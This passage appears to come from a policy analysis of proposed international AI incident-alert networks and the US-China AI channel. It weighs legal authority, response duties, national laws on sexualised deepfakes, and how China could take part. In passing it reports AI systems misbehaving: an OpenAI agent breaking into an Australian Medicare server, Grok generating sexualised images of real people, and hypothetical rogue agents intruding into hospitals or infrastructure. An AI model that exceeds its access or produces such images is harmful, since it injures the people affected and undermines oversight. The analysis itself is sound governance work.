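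That procedure can be fairly simple in the United States. Presidents now conclude executive agreements and non-binding instruments more often than treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Some executive agreements need a simple majority in both houses of Congress, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains, but others rest on an earlier treaty or on the president's independent powers.

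The State Department cited only the president's constitutional powers as authority for agreements with Italy and Estonia on protecting classified information, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). An alert agreement would be similar, so a president could probably sign one without Congress. But courts have said little about how far this power reaches, and such an agreement probably could not force American companies to report incidents.

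A non-binding memorandum is easier still. The United States has recently concluded memoranda with Poland and Romania on countering foreign information manipulation, and a multilateral understanding on military AI.

The State Department must report executive agreements and important non-binding instruments to Congress every month. The Cato Institute (2026) cites a government audit of 311 agreements and instruments that the department reported between October 2023 and March 2025. Nearly a third were late, and one took almost five months. The department often missed this legal deadline even though it was reporting to its own country's legislature.

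The American states that receive developer reports could not join a binding network themselves. The Constitution restricts their power to make agreements with foreign nations, according to The ALI Adviser's *Executive Agreements and Nonbinding Instruments in the U.S. Foreign Relations Law Restatement*. California could sign a non-binding memorandum, but the federal government would have to make any binding commitment.

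Hodes hopes to have agreements working within months, which is realistic for memoranda but optimistic for anything binding. The Council of Europe's AI convention opened for signature in September 2024 and needs only five ratifications to take effect, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). By March 2026, 18 countries and the European Union had signed it, but it was still not in force, according to *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026). The nuclear notification convention took only weeks, but governments negotiated it just after Chernobyl.

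Domestic laws are slow too. The European Parliament announced in mid-January 2026 that it would push for a ban on "nudification" apps, Eunews reported. The ban began to apply on December 2, more than ten months later. That was quick for the EU, partly because the Commission had already proposed amending the AI Act in November 2025, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* explains.

The sensible order would be to sign a memorandum first and then have each member write the duty into its own law. The memorandum would get the contacts and forms working, and the law would later protect an official who sends an alert that a minister would prefer to delay.

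Members would also need rules for leaving. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses START, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which let a party withdraw with six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. Russia later suspended its participation in a successor treaty, New START, and accused the United States of non-compliance.

A state in an alert network could stop cooperating unannounced, by no longer sending alerts. The usual remedy is for other states to suspend their own duties in return, but that would work poorly here. It would deprive people in the first state of warnings, and an infected system there could keep harming everyone else.

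### A minimum response duty

Hodes does not say what the minimum response duty would contain. It might require five things:

1. Acknowledge. Within 12 hours, confirm that a named official has read the alert.
2. Check domestic exposure. Within 48 hours, find out whether the system is available in the country, whether the government uses it and whether anyone has complained of the same harm.
3. Preserve evidence. Keep the government's own records at once, and order the company to keep its records, or ask it to if the law allows no order.
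4. Connect. If the developer is based in the country, put its technical staff in touch with the sender within 24 hours, or report that it refused.
5. Report back. Within seven days, state in writing what officials found, what they did and what they could not do, with the legal reason.

Almost any government could do all this without new powers. None of these measures would itself remove an image or stop an agent, but the fourth would have mattered in the Medicare case, where Australian intelligence officials waited six days for a call with OpenAI's security team. A request from Washington might well have shortened the wait. The fifth would require a government that decides not to act to explain why in writing.

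The phrase "domestic capabilities" causes more trouble. Each state would judge its own capabilities, so a reluctant state could always decide that it had none. A state with weak laws would also have a lighter duty than a state with strong laws, and could lighten it further by repealing a law.

Both problems would be smaller if the five minimum steps applied without qualification and each member filed a list of its further powers in advance. The list would show which office can demand answers from a company, restrict a service or impose a fine, and roughly how long each takes. Britain's list would show that Ofcom can demand information itself but needs a court order to block a service. Other members would know what to ask for, and a government could not easily deny having a power it had listed.

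### The same alert in four places

Suppose an institute sends an alert in December 2026 that a chatbot on a large social network is producing sexualised images of real people, including children. The table shows what could follow in the EU, the United States, India and South Africa. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found no rules on general-purpose AI in South Africa, which withdrew its draft national AI policy in April.

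| Place | Who could act | Main law | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The AI Office or a national authority; the Commission | AI Act ban; Digital Services Act | Questions the same day; a fine perhaps years later |
| United States | Federal Trade Commission, prosecutors, state attorneys general | Take It Down Act; laws on child abuse images; state consumer law | Removal within 48 hours of a victim's valid request; months for a lawsuit |
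| India | IT ministry | Information Technology Act and its rules | Removal within three hours of a government order |
| South Africa | Police and prosecutors | Cybercrimes Act, which covers real and simulated intimate images | No fixed time |

India could get images removed fastest. In February 2026, after the Grok case, it cut the time a platform has to obey a removal order from 36 hours to three. That leaves the platform little time to check whether the order is justified.

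Under the US Take It Down Act, the 48-hour deadline starts when a victim complains, so an alert from a foreign institute would not trigger it. American platforms must also report apparent child abuse images to a national clearing house, which passes reports to police abroad. An international channel already exists for these images, but it handles individual files rather than the model that produces them.

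The EU has the heaviest penalties. Companies that breach the new ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission also used the Digital Services Act to question Google, Apple and Meta about nudification apps on their services.

Fines take much longer. The Commission opened its first case against X under that Act in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, for faults such as misleading blue check marks, Nairametrics reported.

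Some countries also have no regulator to enforce the ban. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, a summary of a Politico report, says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their AI Act regulators, and that appointments in 11 other countries were temporary.

An AI system's ability to make such images does not by itself breach the ban. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a provider breaches it if the system's purpose is to make them, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes and the system lacks adequate safeguards. An institute could supply evidence on the second condition by recording which requests worked, how often, and whether the company's fix stopped them.

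The EU ban and the Take It Down Act both cover images of intimate parts or explicit sexual activity, but many of Grok's pictures showed people in bikinis or underwear and may fall outside both. An alert should therefore describe the images plainly and avoid labels such as "illegal content", because the law differs between countries.

### Free speech and resistance in Washington

American free-speech law limits what the United States could do about many alerts. Nate Persily, a Stanford law professor, told the Washington Post that broad limits on hateful but legal speech by AI tools would violate the Constitution (*X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’*, 2025). Hodes replies that Grok was an easy case because child sexual abuse material "is not protected expression anywhere".

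The US Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that some wholly computer-generated images of children are protected, but lower courts have generally refused to protect altered pictures of real children.

However, the reply covers only a small part of the Grok case. About one in 200 of the images that the Center for Countering Digital Hate sampled was a sexualised image of a child. Most of the other disputed images showed adults, and American law is less settled on those.

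Free speech is also a weaker defence for a company whose own product makes the picture. In the same article, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, says she expects more courts to deny AI companies immunity because they are "creating the content". DiResta and Szóka (2026) argue in *Grok, ‘Censorship,’ & the Collapse of Accountability* that talk of free speech in this case obscures the company's ethical responsibility for real harm.

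None of this stops the United States from sending or answering an alert, since neither act restricts anyone's speech. The risk comes when an American agency forwards a foreign request to remove lawful material. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may not coerce a private party into suppressing speech for them, and a company that received such a request could claim it had been coerced. The alert form should therefore separate the facts from any removal request, so that the agency can forward the facts alone.

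The administration's hostility to foreign regulation is a more practical obstacle. Yet the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, describes the White House's own control over new models as the "functional equivalent of a licensing regime", in which officials decide on standards, early access and release dates. If that is accurate, the administration objects more to foreign control of AI than to government control in general.

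The US government might accept an alert network if it saw the network as protection for its own systems. Lawfare notes that successive administrations have expected the AI that government uses to be safe and reliable, and have told agencies to reassess a system that presents a serious risk. Agencies cannot do that well without hearing about failures abroad. This argument probably works for AI agents that hack and for faulty models, but much less well for images on a social network.

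### Evidence for fines, and companies that move

Companies, and the governments that protect them, may fear that an alert will become evidence in another country's case. That fear is reasonable, since fines can reach 7% of turnover. Aviation offers a partial answer. Gomez and colleagues point out that international aviation rules require investigators to examine near misses under a no-blame principle. The investigation is meant to prevent future accidents, and courts and regulators decide fault separately.

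The EU would find that separation difficult. Its member of the Network is the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, so officials who read American alerts may work beside those who prepare fines. The EU could send alerts to a different body, such as its cybersecurity agency, and require the AI Office to gather its own evidence. The US government might still doubt that the separation would hold, and AI Office staff would still know anything they had heard about an incident. The fear that alerts will lead to fines makes little sense for incidents that are already public, as Grok's images were, because regulators can collect the evidence themselves.

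It is less clear to what extent companies would move to permissive states to escape the network. The European ban applies to systems that companies offer or people use in the EU, wherever the company is based, so a large developer that wants European customers gains little by moving its headquarters. It might gain more by moving the team that runs internal tests, since an incident during those tests could then fall under a weaker reporting law.

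Small operators are harder to reach. On the day the EU ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU were still accessible, according to a German think tank cited by UA.News. An alert to a permissive host country might achieve nothing. But such sites depend on app stores, search engines and payment firms, many of which have a lot to lose, and the same alert could help other members put pressure on them.

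### Why shared principles do not create mutual recognition

Hodes wants countries to recognise each other's safety assessments on the basis of the OECD AI Principles. According to *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries have signed the recommendation that contains these principles. Hodes gives a figure of more than 50 countries, which may include G20 countries that endorsed a version of the principles.

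The recommendation is a political commitment with no legal force. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says such instruments can still be useful. For example, a company that publishes its conduct under the G7's reporting framework creates a record that a court can later use to judge whether the company took due care. But the paper also says these instruments give a state that will not legislate a place where it "can appear to govern".

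Under the principles, AI systems should be robust, secure and safe, but two countries can agree on that while using different tests and pass marks. Mutual recognition requires much more than shared principles, as drug regulation shows. In 1998 the EU and the United States agreed to rely on each other's inspections of drug factories, but the arrangement did not work until they rewrote it in 2017. American officials then assessed each EU member state's inspectorate, finishing in July 2019. Each side still decides for itself which medicines to approve.

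Recognition also depends on trust, which one failure can damage. European aviation officials used to rely heavily on American certification of American aircraft. After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the European officials reviewed the aircraft themselves before letting it fly again in Europe.

AI institutes have no agreed pass marks and no system for checking each other's assessors, and the products they assess can change every few weeks. Requiring members to accept each other's assessments too early could even increase the regulatory shopping that Hodes wants to end, because a company would choose the most lenient assessor and get access to all the markets at once.

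The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends that countries first compare methods and run joint evaluations, then gradually explore recognising each other's results.

### States without an institute

The World Internet Conference's study is also the best available source on how many countries could take part. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the study, and Hodes was among its many contributors. The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each of 24 countries, using public documents up to August 31, 2026. They used the answers to rate each country from S (best) to D on 22 indicators, and counted S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

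Seven of the 24 countries reached that level for cross-border notification, case sharing and joint exercises, and six did for incident reporting, compared with 14 for taking part in international mechanisms and standards. Governments seem to find it much easier to join a forum than to set up procedures for handling incidents.

To score an A on cross-border notification, as seven countries did, a country must have taken part in a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and have either an agreement on sharing AI risk information or a record of joint warnings. A country that exchanged warnings every week but never joined an exercise would get only a B. None of the questions covers how fast a country shares information, so even the seven may have no deadline for doing so. The researchers also warn that finding no evidence of an arrangement does not prove that none exists.

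Richer countries scored higher overall, but the sample included only three lower-middle- or low-income countries (Egypt, Ethiopia and India). It left out Kenya, the Network's only African member.

Fewer than 30% of the countries had stable arrangements for mutual recognition and cross-border enforcement, but this indicator also calls for caution. A country can score an A without belonging to any recognition agreement if it has taken part in joint investigations, has ruled on foreign AI providers, and has a route for disputes or market access. The result is therefore better evidence about enforcement than about recognition.

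A country without an AI safety institute could receive alerts through its national cybersecurity response team. Small states could also share technical staff through a regional body. Adan and colleagues suggested regional representation for the Network as a whole, because it would be wasteful for every country to build an institute just to join.

They also proposed three levels of membership, with full voting rights and access to all shared resources for countries with established institutes. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) explains the trade-off behind such schemes: a small group of similar countries can move quickly but has less legitimacy, while a global one has more legitimacy and moves slowly. Adapted to alerts, the levels could work like this:

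- Full members would have an institute or equivalent technical body, a contact at all hours and secure systems. They would receive technical details, vote on the rules and accept all five minimum duties.
- Associate members would have a contact at all hours but little technical capacity. They would receive alerts without sensitive details, acknowledge them, preserve their own records and report back, with help from a full member to check their exposure.
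- Receive-only members would provide just a contact, and would get warnings that are safe to circulate widely. They would owe nothing in return except to keep the contact details current.

The last level, receive-only membership, would require little of members and bring in many countries quickly, but it has a serious flaw if those members cannot send notices. A state with no institute can still be the first to see the harm. Malaysia and Indonesia, the first countries to block Grok, might have joined only at this level. Receive-only members should therefore have the right, but no duty, to send a notice labelled as unverified, and a full member should have to check it within a fixed time.

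## Bringing in China

China fits none of these three membership levels well. It has the technical capacity of a full member, but it has no single AI safety institute, and some members would hesitate to send it technical details. Hodes still wants to include China from the start.

Lim and Kok (2026) point out in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States and China make the world's most powerful AI models. A network without China would receive no official notice of incidents that began there. Chinese companies also publish the weights of many of their best models, so anyone can download and run them. If such a model had a dangerous fault, its developer could not recall the copies, and governments would have to warn the people using them.

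China needs incident warnings too. The OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian server in June could have found a similar weakness in a Chinese one, and the Chinese government would have had good reason to wonder who had sent the agent.

### Who would answer for China

China's nearest equivalent to an AI safety institute is the China AI Development and Safety Network, whose English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It introduced itself to foreign governments around the Paris AI summit of February 2025. CnAISDA is an alliance of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its members test models and study their risks, so they could do much of an institute's technical work. But CnAISDA is not a government office, and it has no known power to demand a company's records.

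Several parts of the government hold that power. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates chatbots and other generative AI services for the public. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industry, the Ministry of Science and Technology handles research ethics, and the Ministry of Public Security investigates computer crime. The foreign ministry usually represents China in international talks on AI, but a vice-premier in charge of trade leads the current talks with Washington.

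CNCERT, China's national cybersecurity response team, is probably the best contact for incidents in which an AI agent breaks into servers, and it already works with its foreign counterparts. It would be a poor choice for other harms, and the Cyberspace Administration might be too, since it also censors the internet. Chinese rules treat banned political speech as a safety problem in generative AI. The escalation criteria would have to exclude such speech, or members could receive alerts about chatbot answers that are legal in their own countries.

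### China's emergency planning

China's national emergency response plan, revised in February 2025, lists AI safety among the risks that officials should watch, along with dangers such as epidemics and cyberattacks. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China needed systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. The national committee on cybersecurity standards has since published a guide for companies on how to prepare for, grade and respond to security incidents in generative AI. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for closer monitoring of AI risks.

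None of these measures created a single office that receives AI incident reports and can brief foreign governments. The Chinese government may still learn of some incidents sooner than the US government would, because Chinese law sets reporting deadlines in hours and no US federal law sets such deadlines specifically for AI companies. The likely delay in China is therefore between the government and other countries, while in the United States it is between the company and the government.

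### How the US-China channel came about

The American and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden, but no second round followed. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 without formally agreeing to one.

On September 20, 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lim and Kok, Bessent told reporters afterwards that the dialogue now existed and that the United States had proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how the system would work. Four days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI as part of their regular trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026).

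The leaders adopted the idea at their Washington summit of September 23 to 25. In the Chinese version, published in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), they agreed "to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House version, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost identical but replaces "AI" with "SI", for "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers. China said the next round of the dialogue would take place "in" November, while the United States said "by" November. Neither version mentions national security in its sentence about the channel, so the agreement is broader than what Bessent had described, or perhaps just vaguer.

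In a speech in New York on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The channel would let each side alert the other directly to serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

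Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Back in Washington the next day, Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

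Also on November 20, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this. Such an oral understanding may still influence behaviour, but it does not establish who would take a call after an AI incident.

It is unclear whether the dialogue promised for November took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, an article on the website of Taiwan's United Daily News (聯合新聞網), reported that both sides had confirmed a session for the 27th, apparently of November, and were preparing it within the trade talks. As of December 5, neither government appears to have published an account of such a session. If officials did meet, they have not announced a threshold, a deadline or an office for the channel.

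### The channel beside the proposal

| Feature | Rapid-response proposal | US-China channel as announced |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Eight, including China | Two |
| Trigger | AI harm that crosses a border | "AI incidents"; Bessent has spoken of serious ones |
| Deadline | 24 to 48 hours | None |
| Contents | "Incident data", not defined | Not stated |
| Staffing | Existing institutes | Not stated |
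| Duty to respond | As far as domestic powers allow | None |
| Form | Binding commitments | Parallel statements by the two governments |

The two governments have agreed to the channel, which gives it a clear advantage over the proposal. Its trigger, an "incident", could also turn out to be better than Hodes's, which requires harm. An incident can include a near miss, such as an agent that defenders catch inside a power company's network before it does any damage.

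Experts interviewed by VOA disagree about where the threshold should be. Paul Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent getting into websites or other online systems without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on incidents that badly hurt people or the economy, such as an AI system accidentally attacking a hospital and forcing it to close. The Medicare breach would meet Triolo's threshold but not Chan's.

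Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would therefore need a way to pass a few messages to them within minutes, while technical staff handled the rest.

Triolo suggests that those staff could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. The only officials publicly attached to the dialogue so far are Bessent and He Lifeng, who run economic policy. Starting with them was practical because they were already meeting about tariffs. But a finance ministry is an odd place to send a warning about a rogue agent, and it is unclear who there would know what to ask.

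### When hotlines work

The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because diplomatic messages had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and the delays had frightened both governments. They agreed on a direct teleprinter link in June 1963 and opened it that August. Operators at each end tested it around the clock.

Washington and Moscow used their hotline during the Six-Day War of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty, President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow that the American aircraft flying towards the area were going to investigate. Soviet commanders might otherwise have taken them for an attack. An AI channel would serve much the same purpose if an American agent were out of control in a Chinese network, or a Chinese agent in an American one.

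Under a 1971 agreement, each superpower had to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation. In 1988 they opened permanent centres, staffed at all hours, which exchanged notices about missile launches and arms control. Most of these notices were routine, which was useful because it meant the staff exchanged messages regularly, not just in a crisis.

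American calls to Beijing have been less reliable. Lim and Kok describe the record as patchy and cite May 1999, when American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The presidents had agreed on a direct telephone link a year earlier, but Jiang Zemin did not take Bill Clinton's call for about a week.

In April 2001 an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach someone in authority. In February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from the US defence secretary after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. Both times, the silence came from Chinese leaders who were angry or had not decided what to say, not from faulty equipment. Their officials had little freedom to speak before the leaders decided.

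China has also closed whole channels in protest. The US and Chinese militaries have met to discuss safety at sea under a 1998 agreement. China stopped those meetings in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. They resumed only in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, and have taken place twice a year since.

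Some calls have succeeded. In October 2020 the top American general, Mark Milley, phoned his Chinese counterpart, Li Zuocheng, to tell him that no American attack was coming, because intelligence suggested that Beijing feared one. The public record probably makes hotlines look worse than they are, since refused calls are more likely to be reported than routine ones. Even so, China did not answer in some of the cases where a quick response mattered most.

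This history suggests starting with minor incidents. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking" before the first emergency. If Washington and Beijing reserved the channel for catastrophes, its staff might go years without using it, and the first real message would arrive when both governments were most suspicious. A low threshold for an "alert" and a weekly test message would keep the channel in use. The duty officer on each side would also need standing permission to acknowledge messages and ask technical questions without waiting for the leadership to choose a position.

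The channel is vulnerable because it is part of the trade talks. The current tariff truce runs until January 10, 2027, and analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* expect Beijing to respond to new American restrictions with its own. If either side walked out over tariffs, the AI dialogue might end too. The two militaries have a separate working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on November 2 and 3 (Global Times, *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, 2026). A similar arrangement for AI, run by technical agencies, would at least be less likely to end as a side effect of a trade dispute.

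### Shared danger and mutual suspicion

Supporters of the channel think the two governments need it because they do not trust each other. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that it starts from shared vulnerabilities and does not require "strategic mutual trust." Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure.

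The sceptics have plenty of evidence that the relationship is getting harder. On September 8, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models through distillation (training one model on another's output). The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and China called the accusation groundless. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips in overseas data centres. Bessent said after the meeting that America's lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

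Trump set a limit as soon as the September summit ended. He told reporters, "I'm not looking to open it up", and said the United States was at least a year ahead, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026). VOA reported that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the summit's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship could support.

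Trump's limit clearly rules out giving China access to models, and it is hard to reconcile with Bessent's plan to compare testing methods. It could still allow an incident alert. A first warning about the Medicare breach would have named OpenAI, described what the agent had done and given a contact, and none of that would help anyone build a better model. Cui Fan, a professor in Beijing, thinks the Americans want to separate safety from competition in this way, so that both countries manage the risks while the United States keeps its lead (Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026)).

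A harder objection to answer is that a government could attack a rival with AI agents and then use the channel to call it an accident. The recipient would therefore need something it could check. If the sender listed the internet addresses its agents were using and said it would shut them down by noon, the recipient could see whether the traffic stopped. If it did, that would show the sender was able and willing to stop the intrusion, though not that the intrusion was accidental. The sender would also be giving its rival some useful technical evidence, which is why Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information.

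The channel seems most likely to work when the victim will notice the incident anyway. If a company's AI agents break into a foreign hospital, the company's government loses little by explaining first, and risks retaliation if it stays silent. A government has almost no incentive to report an incident that only the developer knows about, such as the theft of a model's weights or a dangerous failure inside a laboratory. Reporting it would reveal a weakness, and perhaps the existence of a secret model, to the country's main competitor. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that the plan also lacks any role for private companies, which would usually be the first to know about an incident.

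### Three ways to connect China

Full membership would give China the same alerts and duties as every other member. If a Chinese company's AI agent broke into a server in Nairobi, Beijing would have 48 hours from receiving the company's report to tell Kenya directly. Hodes wants full membership for China, and it is the only design that would require China to warn all the other members.

Full membership for China is the option least likely to work soon. China would have to choose an office with authority over several ministries, and the United States would have to accept Chinese officials on the distribution list. The other members might respond by sending vaguer alerts to everyone. Confidentiality labels could keep some details from China, but if China routinely received less than the other members, it would have little reason to send its own alerts promptly.

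As an observer, China could join tests and drills and receive the warnings that are safe to circulate widely. CnAISDA would suit this role, which needs researchers more than legal powers. Staff would get to know each other, as members' staff did in their joint testing exercises. But observers normally have no duty to report, so the other countries would send China warnings with no promise of hearing about Chinese incidents. Beijing may also reject a lesser status. It insists that its relations with Washington rest on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and it has proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation, headquartered in Shanghai.

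The third design uses the bilateral channel. Beijing would alert Washington, which would relay the warning to the other institutes and pass their warnings back to Beijing. This design requires the least of both governments, because they have already agreed to the channel between them.

Relaying reports through Washington would add delay, however. If Beijing and Washington each took 48 hours, Kenya would learn of an incident after four days. Requiring Washington to forward the basic facts within four hours would cut that to 52 hours, but eight or nine other governments would still depend on an American decision. Weeks ago, the White House asked companies to keep new models from Britain's institute, and officials who wanted to secure American systems first would have a reason to hold back a Chinese warning too.

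A second relay would reduce that risk. Singapore is a good candidate because it belongs to the Network and works closely with both countries. Beijing could send the same basic warning to Washington and Singapore, and either could forward it. Sensitive details could stay in the bilateral channel, so China would not have to worry about ten governments reading them. Smaller countries could also use Singapore to reach Beijing when relations between China and the United States were bad.

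The relay is the most realistic place to begin, with CnAISDA as an observer at drills if Beijing accepts. Washington and Beijing would first have to settle the details they have not announced, above all an office at each end and a rule allowing warnings to be passed on. Members could consider full membership once China had named an office with the authority to answer and both sides had sent and acknowledged test messages for perhaps a year. That year should include at least one serious dispute over chips or Taiwan, because a line that works only when relations are good would not help much with a rogue agent.
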